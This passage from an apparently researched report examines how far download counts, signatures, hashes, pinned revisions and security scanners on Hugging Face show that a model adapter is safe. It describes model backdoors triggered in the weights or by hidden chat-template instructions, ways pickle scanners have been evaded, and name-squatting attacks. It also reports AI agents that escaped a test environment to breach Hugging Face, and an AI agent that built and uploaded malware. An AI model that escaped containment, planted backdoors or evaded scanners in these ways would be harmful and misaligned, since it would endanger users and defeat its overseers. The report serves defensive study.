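How far the argument extends depends on how often people see the fault. Suppose that N people use an adapter independently. Each has a probability p of seeing the bad behavior and, having seen it, a probability q of recognizing it as a fault and reporting it. The chance of at least one report is:

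1 − (1 − pq)ᴺ

The table below sets q at 1 percent and uses invented values of p. The smaller audience is 200 users, which is more than most models on the hub attract. The larger is 244,000, the audience Open-OSS/privacy-filter would have had if each download had come from a different real user.

| Behavior | Users who see it | Chance of a report with 200 users | Chance with 244,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
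| Obvious fault | 1 in 2 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Backdoor with an uncommon trigger | 1 in 100,000 | 0.002% | 2.4% |
| Backdoor with a trigger only the attacker knows | None | 0% | 0% |

Using the same q throughout favors the argument. Someone who asks the cooking adapter about a picnic by a lighthouse and reads a sentence praising cinnamon has no reason to suspect the adapter. To discover the problem, they would have to ask again without the trigger word or ask the base model the same question, and few people do this when an answer looks normal.

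A backdoor meant to influence ordinary users needs a trigger that they will type, so a large audience offers some protection if the output is strange enough to notice. But if the trigger is a politician's name and the output is a slightly slanted answer, thousands of people may see it and assume that the base model has that opinion.

The Open-OSS case could support the argument, because the malicious repository spent less than a day at the top of the list. But HiddenLayer's researchers found it by reading a script, and nobody can find a backdoor in an adapter's weights that way.

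A repository can be downloaded many times despite an obvious fault. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes one that was presented as a small version of Alibaba's Qwen2 but contained no model, only a script that used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency. It had 28,412 downloads by October 28, 2026. Antipov reports a warning from researchers at Pluto Security that downloads do not equal infected servers. The same warning applies to Düzgün (2026), who counts 2,428 downloads of five malicious repositories as victims in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

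### Long use by known organizations

A more careful argument for trusting an adapter relies on who has used it and for how long. If several well-known companies had used the same adapter for two years and said so publicly, that would be much better evidence than a rapid rise in likes. Such companies have reasons to test an adapter on their own data, and they have staff who can investigate odd answers. They are also much harder to fake than user accounts.

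Users who skip anything less than a few months old would also avoid most fake-star campaigns. A study by He and colleagues found that 84 percent of the GitHub projects with such campaigns were active for less than ten days. Bought stars attracted real attention for less than two months, after which they became a disadvantage.

The hub's counters can't provide this better evidence because they don't identify who downloaded a model. According to a reply in the forum thread about falling totals, Hugging Face offers detailed access logs only for an organization's own repositories. A long history of downloads may also be misleading. In their main measure of popularity, Longpre and colleagues ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody is really using.

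A user would therefore have to find the organizations' own public statements and check that they used the same version. Users can often find such statements about a major base model, but probably not about a stranger's role-playing adapter. The statements justify more confidence that the adapter has no obvious faults and no backdoor with a common trigger. If only the attacker knows the trigger, each organization's chance of noticing the backdoor is still zero, however long it has used the adapter.

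## What a publisher's name, a signature and a hash establish

Public statements from an adapter's long-term users help a newcomer only if the newcomer can get the same adapter. To be sure of that, the newcomer has to know the file's origin (who published it) and its integrity (whether its bytes are the ones those users had). Computer security has reliable tools for checking both, but these tools don't test the adapter's behavior, meaning what a model writes with the adapter in place. A user who takes a good result from them as evidence about behavior is assuming that the publisher is honest and knows what the adapter does.

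### Hashes, signatures and pinned revisions

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing one bit of an adapter's weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one. Someone who has tested an adapter can therefore publish its hash, and anyone who calculates the same hash from their own download has the same file. The published hash must come from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who controls a repository can replace both the file and the hash on its model card.

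A digital signature connects a hash to whoever holds a particular secret key. The publisher keeps the secret key k and gives everyone a matching public key K. For a file M with the hash H(M), the publisher calculates a signature σ, which anyone can check:

σ = Sign(k, H(M))

Verify(K, H(M), σ) = valid or invalid

A valid result means that someone with the secret key k signed exactly this file. The user still has to know that the public key K belongs to the publisher and hope that nobody has stolen k. The calculation uses the file's bytes and the keys, not prompts or the model's output, so a backdoored adapter can have a valid signature just as a harmless one can.

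Publishers can sign a single change or a complete model. Hugging Face repositories use Git, a system that records each change as a "commit". Git lets people enter any author name in a commit, including someone else's. Hugging Face therefore supports signing commits with GPG, an encryption program, so that visitors can check which key holder made the change. A model signature typically covers a list of hashes, one for each of the model's files. The publisher distributes the signature with the files, so a user can check a copy that came from another website or a colleague's disk.

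Git also identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the files and the earlier history. A user can pin a revision by giving this hash along with the repository's name, and every download will then contain the same files. A branch name or a version label such as "v1.0" does not guarantee this, because the repository's owner can move it to another commit.

| Evidence | What it establishes about origin | What it establishes about integrity |
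|---|---|---|
| Account name | Which account published the file | Nothing |
| Hash | Nothing | The file matches one whose hash the user already knows |
| Signed commit | Which key holder made the change | The repository's files are as they were at signing |
| Model signature | Which key holder signed the model | The files are as they were at signing, wherever the user got them |
| Pinned revision | Nothing | Every download contains the same files |

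None of these checks shows how an adapter behaves, but a hash helps users use other people's test results. If a laboratory tests an adapter and publishes the hash with its results, those results apply to every copy with that hash, provided the user runs it with the same base model and settings.

### How a tested adapter can change

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) warn in *Model Namespace Reuse* that software which requests a model by name alone automatically fetches the latest version. A user might test the cooking adapter on Monday and be satisfied with it. If the publisher uploads different weights to the same repository on Tuesday, the user's program will find its saved copy out of date when it starts on Wednesday and download the new one. The page may look the same. Likes and downloads belong to the repository, so the new weights keep those earned by the old ones.

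Most such updates are probably honest improvements, but attackers can update their models too. Düzgün found two malicious models whose uploader rewrote their chat templates days after publishing them. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each commit triggers a malware scan, which can take a few minutes. A user who downloads the latest version during that time gets files that the scanner has not finished checking.

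To keep using the combination they tested, users have to pin both the adapter's repository and the base model's, because the model's output depends on W as well as on A and B. Uploaders can leave the base model's revision out of the settings file. If the base model's owner then changes W, the sum W + sBA changes too, even though every byte of the adapter is the same.

Hashes and signatures also stop being useful when someone repackages a model. Converting an adapter to GGUF or merging it into a base model changes the bytes, so the result no longer matches the original publisher's hash. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but that signature identifies only them. If the conversion tool always gives the same output, a user could repeat the conversion from a pinned copy of the original and compare the results, but this is a lot of work for someone who chose the converted file for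 convenience.

### Borrowed names

A Hugging Face repository name has two parts, an account and a model, separated by a slash. The hub controls who can upload to an account, but an uploader can give a model almost any name.

Huynh and Hardouin's *PoisonGPT* (2023) is the best-known early demonstration of imitating a publisher's name. Their company, Mithril Security, was developing a tool to prove where models come from. They edited GPT-J-6B, a model by the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it to an account called "EleuterAI", without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1 percent.

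This is a weak test of whether anyone would notice the edit, because there is no reason for a benchmark about toxic language to include a question about the moon landing. But it shows why a hub would find it hard to test uploads, since it would have to think of the right question. The demonstration also did not measure how many people a misspelled name would fool. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not mention the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security announced what it had done.

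Huynh and Hardouin edited a whole model, but the same attack could work with an adapter. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which adds a matrix of rank one to the model's weights. This matrix has the same form as sBA with r equal to 1, so an adapter of less than 100 kilobytes could contain it.

Huynh and Hardouin did not consider the impersonation hard to defend against, because it relies on a user's spelling mistake and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the real account. The counterfeit Qwen2 models of 2026 suggest that many users, or the people who write their software, don't check the account. Antipov reports that researchers at Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September. The repositories supposedly contained small test versions of Qwen2, and together they had more than 32,000 downloads. Nearly nine-tenths of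 these were of MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, the one with a cryptocurrency miner and no model. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics cards.

The attacker used the model's name but not the publisher's, so a user could easily have rejected all 31 and avoided the harm by accepting Qwen2 only from the Qwen team's own account. The attack also required the user to turn on a setting that lets Python code supplied with a model run on the computer.

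### Abandoned names

In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of a risk that remains even when the user has the correct model name. At the time, anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and create a model with the same name as one the old account had published. Software that still requested the old name would then receive the new model.

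If the original owner deletes the account, users of its models get an error until somebody registers the name. They get no such warning if the owner first transfers the model to another account, for example after a company merger, because Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection ends and users start to receive the attacker's model.

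Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI listed several models as verified for use although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the missing names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container running the model, which was isolated and had limited permissions. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. The researchers removed the malicious code after each demonstration. They also searched GitHub and found thousands of projects, some of them well known, that referred to models under names an attacker could register.

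After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained for anyone who retrieves models by name. They did not report finding an attacker who had used the method.

Both demonstrations delivered code, but an attacker could also use an abandoned name to deliver altered weights. Adapters are exposed to this because their settings files usually identify the base model by name. If the account that published the base model no longer exists, whoever registers the account's name can choose the weights W that the adapter's correction applies to. An operator who gives vLLM a list of permitted repositories also relies on names.

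Pinning a revision works well here because the attacker's new repository wouldn't contain the commit the user asked for, so the download would fail. The attacker could upload the original commit from an old copy, but its identifier would still lead to the original files. Pinning can't bring back a model its owner has deleted, which is one reason Saraf and Balassiano advise organizations to keep their own copies of important models.

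### The July 2026 intrusion

An account name is also only as reliable as the hub's own security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had reached a small number of its internal datasets and some of the credentials its services use. The company said it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site).

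A later summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that the agents obtained write permissions but that Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes in its released software. According to OpenAI, the agents also found 14 exposed user credentials with write access to the hub and changed a private source-code repository in a branch that nobody merged.

No published adapter is known to have changed because of the intrusion. But someone with a user's credentials can upload a file under that user's account name. Visitors would see the right publisher, and only a missing or invalid signature could warn them, provided that the publisher normally signs files and keeps the secret key somewhere else. The finding about public models comes from Hugging Face, which holds the logs, but anyone who had recorded an adapter's hash before July could check that file without relying on the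 company.

### An honest publisher with a backdoored adapter

Suppose a well-known food company publishes the cooking adapter. It trained the adapter on recipes and advice from public forums. Someone had planted examples there in which answers to questions containing "lighthouse" ended with praise for cinnamon, and nobody at the company noticed. The company signs the adapter, and users check the signature, compare the hash and pin the revision. Every check succeeds and gives a correct result, but the adapter still has the backdoor.

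The company could make the same mistake by merging a stranger's adapter into a base model because the adapter improved the model's answers. The company's signature would then cover the merged weights, including the stranger's contribution, and users would see only the company's name. In both cases, the signature establishes that the company released these weights, but not that it knows everything they do.

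Huynh and Hardouin wanted cryptographic proof that particular weights came from a particular dataset and training program. They argued that outsiders can't check a publisher's account by repeating the training, because randomness in the hardware and software prevents them from getting identical weights, and because large models cost too much to retrain. An adapter trained on a few dozen examples costs much less to retrain. With the same data, an outsider could train a second adapter and compare its answers with the first one's, which might expose a publisher who lied about the training. The comparison wouldn't expose the planted forum posts, because both adapters would learn from them. Cryptographic proof wouldn't expose them either, because it would correctly identify the dataset without revealing that it was poisoned.

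Knowing the publisher is still a sensible reason to prefer an adapter to one from an unknown account. A company that signs an adapter can lose customers or face a lawsuit if it turns out to be malicious, and the signature makes it hard to deny having released the file. The company therefore has good reasons not to plant a backdoor and some reason to look for one. Signatures and hashes also make a recall possible. The company can publish a signed list of the affected files' hashes, and users can search their computers for those files and go back to an earlier revision.

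Deterrence works on people who intend harm and expect to be identified. It can't stop the food company from releasing a backdoor it doesn't know about, although fear of embarrassment might lead it to choose its training data more carefully. It also has little effect on someone who can open another account. Antipov reports that Pluto Security could not establish who was behind the counterfeit Qwen2 models. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the accounts from the first wave, and 19 more repositories appeared a few days later.

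A recall can begin only after someone discovers the problem, which may never happen if only the attacker knows the trigger. The recall also has to reach the copies, and a list of hashes finds exact duplicates but misses merged and converted versions. Copies can remain available even after a hub blocks a known malicious repository. When Antipov wrote, Hugging Face had blocked the most downloaded of the counterfeit Qwen2 models, but a copy from another account was still available.

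## Malicious code in model files and what scanners catch

A list of hashes can only be used to find files that someone has already identified as harmful. To look for new ones, Hugging Face runs several security scanners on uploaded files and shows the results next to each file. For most adapters, these results are the closest thing to an official inspection. The scanners check mainly for malicious code, which a repository can carry in several ways.

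### How opening a pickle file can run code

A model in memory is a collection of Python objects, such as matrices, lists and settings. To save the model, a program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialization. A program that loads the model rebuilds the objects from the bytes.

A pickle file stores a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that the program that opens the file carries out these instructions in order. Most are harmless, such as those that place a number or a piece of text in temporary storage. The danger comes from two types of instruction, one that imports a Python function by name and one that calls that function with arguments taken from the file. Legitimate files use them to rebuild complicated objects, for example by calling the function that creates a matrix, but the format also allows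 a file to import and call unrelated functions.

A pickle file can't define a new function, but it can import a built-in Python function that runs any text as code, and supply the text. In Hugging Face's demonstration, a doctored file printed a taunting message and then returned the data the user expected. A pickled adapter could likewise copy the user's passwords and then load two working matrices, so the user would see nothing wrong.

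PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has traditionally saved them with pickle. Since version 2.6, it has by default opened files in a restricted mode that accepts weights but refuses to call arbitrary functions. People who run older versions, or who turn the restriction off to load an old file, don't have this protection.

A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, so it has no instructions to carry out. According to Hugging Face, the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format.

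Pickle has survived on the hub partly because people keep old files. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7 percent of the repositories that had adopted safetensors did so through Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. Of the repositories that used the tool, 98.7 percent also kept their original PyTorch files. A repository with a safetensors file may therefore still contain a pickle file, and the user has to make sure that their program opens the safetensors one.

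New repositories also contain pickle files. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner, examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3 percent. The share is probably lower among adapters, because the PEFT library saves in safetensors by default.

### Other ways a repository can run code

Some models need calculations that standard software doesn't include, so their publishers supply Python files and name them in the model's settings. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, runs these files only if the user sets the trust_remote_code option to true. The files can then run before the program has read any weights.

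The option's name implies a judgment that few users are equipped to make. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes how users trust the hub's interface and default settings, the hub's operators trust contributors to publish safely, and contributors depend on the hub to isolate and verify their uploads. With each party relying on another, it is quite possible that nobody has read the code.

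An attacker can also ask the user to run a script by hand, as in the Open-OSS/privacy-filter case. HiddenLayer reports that the script first displayed fake training output, then fetched its real instructions from a public text-sharing site. The attacker could therefore change the malware without editing the repository. Scanning every uploaded file could have revealed the script, but not the password-stealing program.

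Models made with Keras, another machine-learning library, may include a "Lambda layer", which stores Python code inside the model. Programs for running models can also have flaws that let an attacker run code. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (June 4, 2026) reported a serious flaw in Transformers that the company Pluto Security had discovered. An attacker could put the name of a second repository into one of a model's settings. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), Transformers would then download Python code from that repository and run it with the user's full permissions.

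The attack worked even if the user had left trust_remote_code off. Safetensors offered no protection, because the attack used the settings file and not the weights. SiliconANGLE lists the affected versions as 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, on computers that also had the optional "kernels" package, whereas INCIBE lists every version before 5.3.0. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 on March 4, three months before Pluto Security made it public. Pluto Security estimated that vulnerable versions had been downloaded 232 million times. That figure counts downloads, many of which would have been automated, and does not measure how many computers were attacked. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) records a second flaw, in the way Transformers 5.2.0 loaded one type of model, that also overrode the user's trust_remote_code setting.

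Adapter users are also exposed to these problems through the base model, because a program that fetches the base model also reads the settings file in its repository. An adapter that contains no code can still direct the user's program to a repository that does, and a clean scan of the adapter applies only to the adapter's own files.

The hub's own computers face similar risks when they process uploads. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in the company's data-processing system.

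### The scanners on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's documentation describes four scanners that look for malicious code. Two are ClamAV, a free antivirus program from the networking company Cisco, and Picklescan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face helps develop. The other two come from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog.

| Scanner | Files it reads | What it flags | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
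| ClamAV | Every file | Malware, including malicious code in common pickle-based formats | At each commit |
| Picklescan | Pickle files | Imports of functions that could be dangerous | At each upload of a pickle file |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories | Anything that lets a model file run code, whatever its purpose | After upload, alongside the hub's own scans |
| JFrog | Model files and their settings files | Embedded code that looks malicious on closer analysis | After upload; the hub gives no schedule |

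ClamAV didn't originally cover malicious pickle files, and the hub's guide to pickle scanning still describes it as not covering them. Cisco has since announced an update that detects dangerous code in model files such as .pt and .pkl.

Picklescan reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and extracts the names of the functions the file imports. The hub displays these names next to the file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and says users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe. The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

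The two commercial scanners, Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's tool, cover more formats. Guardian also uses reports from outside researchers, who earn rewards for finding new attacks, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. Code in a model file is often harmless, so JFrog's tool analyzes any code it finds before raising an alarm, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. *ShadowPickle* (2026), a study of ways around model scanners, also lists VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs. A separate "secrets" scan looks for passwords and access keys in uploaded files, which mainly protects uploaders who publish them by accident.

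None of the documented warnings blocks a download. Hugging Face says that when its malware scan finds an unsafe file, it warns visitors and advises the owner to delete the file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported in 2024 that users could still download and open pickle files marked "unsafe". Hugging Face's staff can disable a repository, but they do that separately, often after someone has reported it. Protect AI and JFrog both sell products that block dangerous models automatically.

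A warning on a web page is also easy to miss when a program fetches the model by name, because the user may never open the page. A file without a badge hasn't necessarily passed, because it may still be waiting for a scan or the scan may have ended in an error.

### What the scanners have missed

In 2024 JFrog counted about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code, after excluding false alarms, and most of them used PyTorch files. JFrog also found that most of the apparently malicious code on the hub came from researchers and bounty hunters, who might make a model file open the computer's calculator to prove that it could run a command.

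A model from the account baller423 was more worrying, because it connected the victim's computer to a remote machine and gave that machine control. The remote machine's internet address belonged to a South Korean research network, so this may have been an experiment too. JFrog let the model connect from a decoy computer filled with fake passwords, but the connection closed after a day without anyone sending a command. Users complained on the page of another model, which had a similar name, that they had been its victims, and Hugging Face blocked it after several reports. Hugging Face's scanner also gave no warning about JFrog's own test model, which could run arbitrary code.

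In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe, and named the technique "nullifAI". The attacker had used an unusual compression format, and the malicious instructions came before a fault in the file that made picklescan stop with an error. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed picklescan to handle broken files.

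Later that year, JFrog found three more flaws in picklescan, all rated critical. It reported them in June, the tool's maintainer fixed them in September, and JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) made them public in December. One attack used a misleading file extension to make picklescan apply the wrong test. Another damaged the file's archive in a way that stopped picklescan from scanning it but didn't stop PyTorch from loading it. The third used a dangerous function whose name didn't exactly match an entry on picklescan's list, so the tool rated it "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

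Most of these failures happened because Picklescan and PyTorch are separate programs that can interpret the same file differently. An attacker may be able to use any such difference to create a file that Picklescan reads as empty or broken but PyTorch loads normally. A scanner's developers can fix each difference only after they learn about it. A scan that ends in an error is as suspicious as a warning, and JFrog advises organizations to delete any model whose scan fails for any reason.

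Another weakness of Picklescan is that it relies on a blocklist, a list of forbidden functions. Such a list is hard to keep complete because Python and its libraries contain thousands of functions, and new versions add more. ReversingLabs reported that another company, Checkmarx, had already found functions that could run code but were missing from the list. In 2026, *ShadowPickle* tested ten scanners and four hubs with attacks built from functions in Python's standard libraries. The attacks got past leading scanners and Hugging Face's defenses.

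A scanner can instead use an allowlist, which rejects every function that nobody has approved. Hugging Face's guide to pickle scanning proposes one. JFrog prefers a blocklist that a research team keeps up to date, because a strict allowlist can slow developers down and tempt them to switch the check off. That argument is reasonable for elaborate models that call many functions but weak for adapters, because a LoRA adapter consists of matrices. A program needs only a handful of functions to rebuild them from a pickle file and none from safetensors.

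*DITTO* reports the best recent results, using a scanner that examines how a pickle file uses a function as well as which function it imports. The scanner was tested on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones, which included a kind of attack that the researchers had discovered themselves. It detected all 92 in each of three runs and never failed to complete a scan. This gives about 95 percent confidence that it would miss fewer than 3.3 percent of similar attacks, but attackers have a strong incentive to design different ones.

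### False alarms and scan totals

Scanners also flag many harmless files. JFrog (2025) analyzed the models that Hugging Face's pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and concluded that more than 96 percent were false positives. Many of these contained a common Python function that retrieves part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to reach a dangerous command, but ordinary image-recognition models use it to find their own components.

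More than 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including one with three million downloads a month. Many received it because they contained a Lambda layer, regardless of the code inside. JFrog found a malicious model among them that ran a command on the user's computer, but users could not tell it from thousands of harmless models with the same label. Another model had passed as safe even though it downloaded and loaded a second, malicious model.

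JFrog published these results while announcing its own scanner for the hub, and the 96 percent figure depends partly on how it defines a false alarm. JFrog counts a warning about harmless code as a false alarm. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian instead treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code seems to do, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something ordinary. The two companies could therefore label the same file differently even if they agreed on what it contains.

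This policy affects how to interpret Protect AI's totals. By April 1, 2025, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That is about seven issues per flagged model, and if each model had its own repository, Guardian had flagged 3.7 percent of the repositories. The announcement doesn't give separate counts for models with attacks and models with harmless code. JFrog's count of about 100 harmful models, although a year older and limited to certain formats, suggests that attacks made up a very small share. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reported that the five malicious GGUF models Düzgün described came from Malspark's scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories in late November 2026.

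JFrog worries that people who see so many warnings will start to ignore them. That would be unwise even if JFrog's figure is exactly right, because one in 25 files marked "unsafe" would still be malicious. Few people would open an email attachment with that level of risk, and adapter users can usually find or request a safetensors version instead.

### An AI agent that published malware

On November 24, 2026, a new Hugging Face account published what it presented as an improved version of a small Llama model. JFrog found that the repository contained a program that steals passwords and access keys, but no working model. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes JFrog's investigation.

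The attacker had put the malicious code in custom Python files, two pickle files, and a chat template designed to escape the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates. The Python files would run only if a user turned on trust_remote_code. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle files and the template by default.

The program was designed to send stolen data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, it ran on the computer that had created it and sent the attacker's own data there. That data included an OpenAI access key, a database password and a list of tasks. From it, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the malware. The agent was running on ARTEX, a system for automated hacking, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

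Over the next five hours the account published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how programs load a tokenizer, and changed its name. It then published a second fake model, mistral-7b-utterance, which had no weights. The malicious code was in Python files, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The code searched for the settings and stored models of a model-serving system that appears to belong to one specific company.

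Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, including two the attacker had set up to receive stolen data. JFrog found no data from real victims in those two. The quick removal is encouraging, but it depended on JFrog noticing the account, and the attacker's mistake had revealed much about the operation. The case also shows how easily an attacker can now try different approaches until the hub displays no warning.

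### A clean scan of a backdoored adapter

The cooking adapter with the "lighthouse" trigger can be a much simpler upload. Suppose its repository contains a model card, an ordinary settings file that names the genuine Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base model, and a safetensors file with the matrices A and B, whose values contain the backdoor. The repository has no Python files, pickle files or chat template.

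ClamAV reads all three files and finds no malware. Picklescan has no pickle file to examine. Guardian finds no way for the files to run code, and JFrog's scanner finds no embedded code to analyze. The hub therefore shows the repository as safe.

These results are all correct. The files contain no malicious code, so anyone can download and open them without giving the uploader control of their computer. But the model still ends its answer by praising cinnamon when a user asks about a picnic by a lighthouse.

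A comparison with an honest adapter shows why a better code scanner wouldn't help. Suppose someone trains a second adapter on the same recipes without the lighthouse examples, using the same rank and the same target matrices. The two weight files have identical headers, and both contain the same number of values in the same order. If a scanner's result depends only on the header h and the length n of the file, then

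scan(h₁, n₁) = scan(h₂, n₂), because h₁ = h₂ and n₁ = n₂

The adapters differ only in their weights, so the scanner would need a way to determine which weights produce which sentences. ClamAV could recognize the backdoored file by its fingerprint, but only after someone had done the difficult work of identifying the file as backdoored and had added its fingerprint to ClamAV's database.

To find the backdoor by testing, the hub would have to load the base model, apply the adapter, ask a question containing "lighthouse" and recognize that the sentence about cinnamon doesn't belong in the answer. None of the four scanners does any of this.

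Cost is only part of the explanation. According to Cisco, ClamAV checks a model file in milliseconds, whereas a language model typically takes a second or more to write an answer. If the hub asked each of 300,000 adapters 1,000 questions, at one second per answer on a single processor, the test would take about 83,000 processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost less than $170,000, which a large company could afford. The hub would still have to choose questions that reveal a problem, such as questions about lighthouses, and decide what counts as a wrong answer when adapters are supposed to change the model's answers.

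### Whether any scanner claims to test behavior

Some descriptions of the scanners could be mistaken for claims that they test what a model writes. For example, Hugging Face says JFrog's tool "detects malicious behavior in machine learning models". In computer security, "behavior" usually means what a program does to the machine, such as opening a network connection, and the rest of the description is about code inside model files.

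Cisco's announcement of the ClamAV update mentions backdoored model files among the dangers of shared AI, and quotes Julien Chaumond, Hugging Face's chief technology officer, promising "comprehensive protection" against ordinary malware and threats unique to AI models. But the new ability it describes is detecting malicious code in formats such as .pt and .pkl. Users would be mistaken to think Chaumond's phrase covers a backdoor in an adapter's weights.

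JFrog and Protect AI look for one kind of backdoor that affects a model's answers, which security researchers call an architectural backdoor. Formats such as ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel store the steps of a model's calculation together with its weights. An attacker can insert extra steps that check the input for a trigger and return a fixed answer when they find it. A scanner can look for these steps by reading the file, without running the model.

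This check is useful for those formats but has nothing to examine in a LoRA adapter saved as safetensors. The file stores no calculation steps, because the PEFT library supplies them.

In July 2026, the security section of Hugging Face's documentation listed malware, pickle and secrets scanning, along with scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. It listed no tests of a model's output and none of the detectors researchers have built for backdoored weights.

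## Hidden instructions in chat templates

The cooking adapter's backdoor is in its weights, where a code scanner can't find it. An attacker could produce the same sentence about cinnamon with a few lines of readable text in a chat template. Code scanners miss these lines too, because the lines don't attack the computer or alter the weights. In November 2026 a researcher searched every public model repository on Hugging Face for lines like these.

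### How a template builds the prompt

A language model reads a single stream of text, but a chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person's words and "assistant" for the model's replies. The chat template converts this list into text. It puts special markers around each message to show its role and adds a marker at the end for the start of the next reply. Each family of models learns its own markers in training, so a template with the wrong ones can make the answers worse.

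Most authors write templates in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. These features have legitimate uses, such as describing the tools a model may call. Elliott (2026) points out in *The Program You Never Read* that the template runs on every prompt, not just when the model loads.

A template could check the user's latest message for the word "lighthouse" and, if the word is there, add a system message with an instruction to end the reply with a sentence praising cinnamon. If someone then asks about a picnic by a lighthouse, the chat window shows the question as typed, because it displays the stored messages. The added system message exists only in the template's output, which goes to the model and which chat programs don't normally display.

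Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define such an altered template T′ in terms of the original template T, the conversation m, the trigger τ and the hidden instruction π:

T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before, so it behaves just as the untouched model would. A backdoor trained into the weights can only approximate this, because the training may also slightly change the model's other answers.

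A template can also attack the computer directly, but only if the program running it has a flaw. JFrog describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, that let a template run Python code in versions before 0.2.72. Cyber Security News reported a similar flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in the model server SGLang. Developers can fix such flaws by running templates in a restricted environment, but a template can still add a sentence to the prompt because templates are designed to add text.

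### Tests on 18 models

The company Pillar Security demonstrated the attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes an altered template for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini that made the model insert a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. The model still answered requests for jokes or general information normally.

In the later study, Fogel and colleagues measured how reliably the attack works. They tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using the original and the altered template, each with and without the trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was a polite request for precision, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In another, when the prompt requested references, the template added an instruction to include the attacker's link.

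| Template | Trigger present | Correct answers | Answers with the attacker's visible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 89.6% | 0% |
| Original | Yes | About 90% | 0% |
| Altered | No | About 90% | 0% |
| Altered | Yes | 14.8% | About 90% |

Each model answered 500 factual questions per condition. Accuracy in the two middle rows differed from the first row by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood under normal conditions but answered medicine when the trigger was present.

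The success rate fell to 81 percent when the model had to hide the link in a web-page comment, and to 67 percent when it had to encode the link. The paper's summary gives a rate above 80 percent, which is true of the first two versions but not the third.

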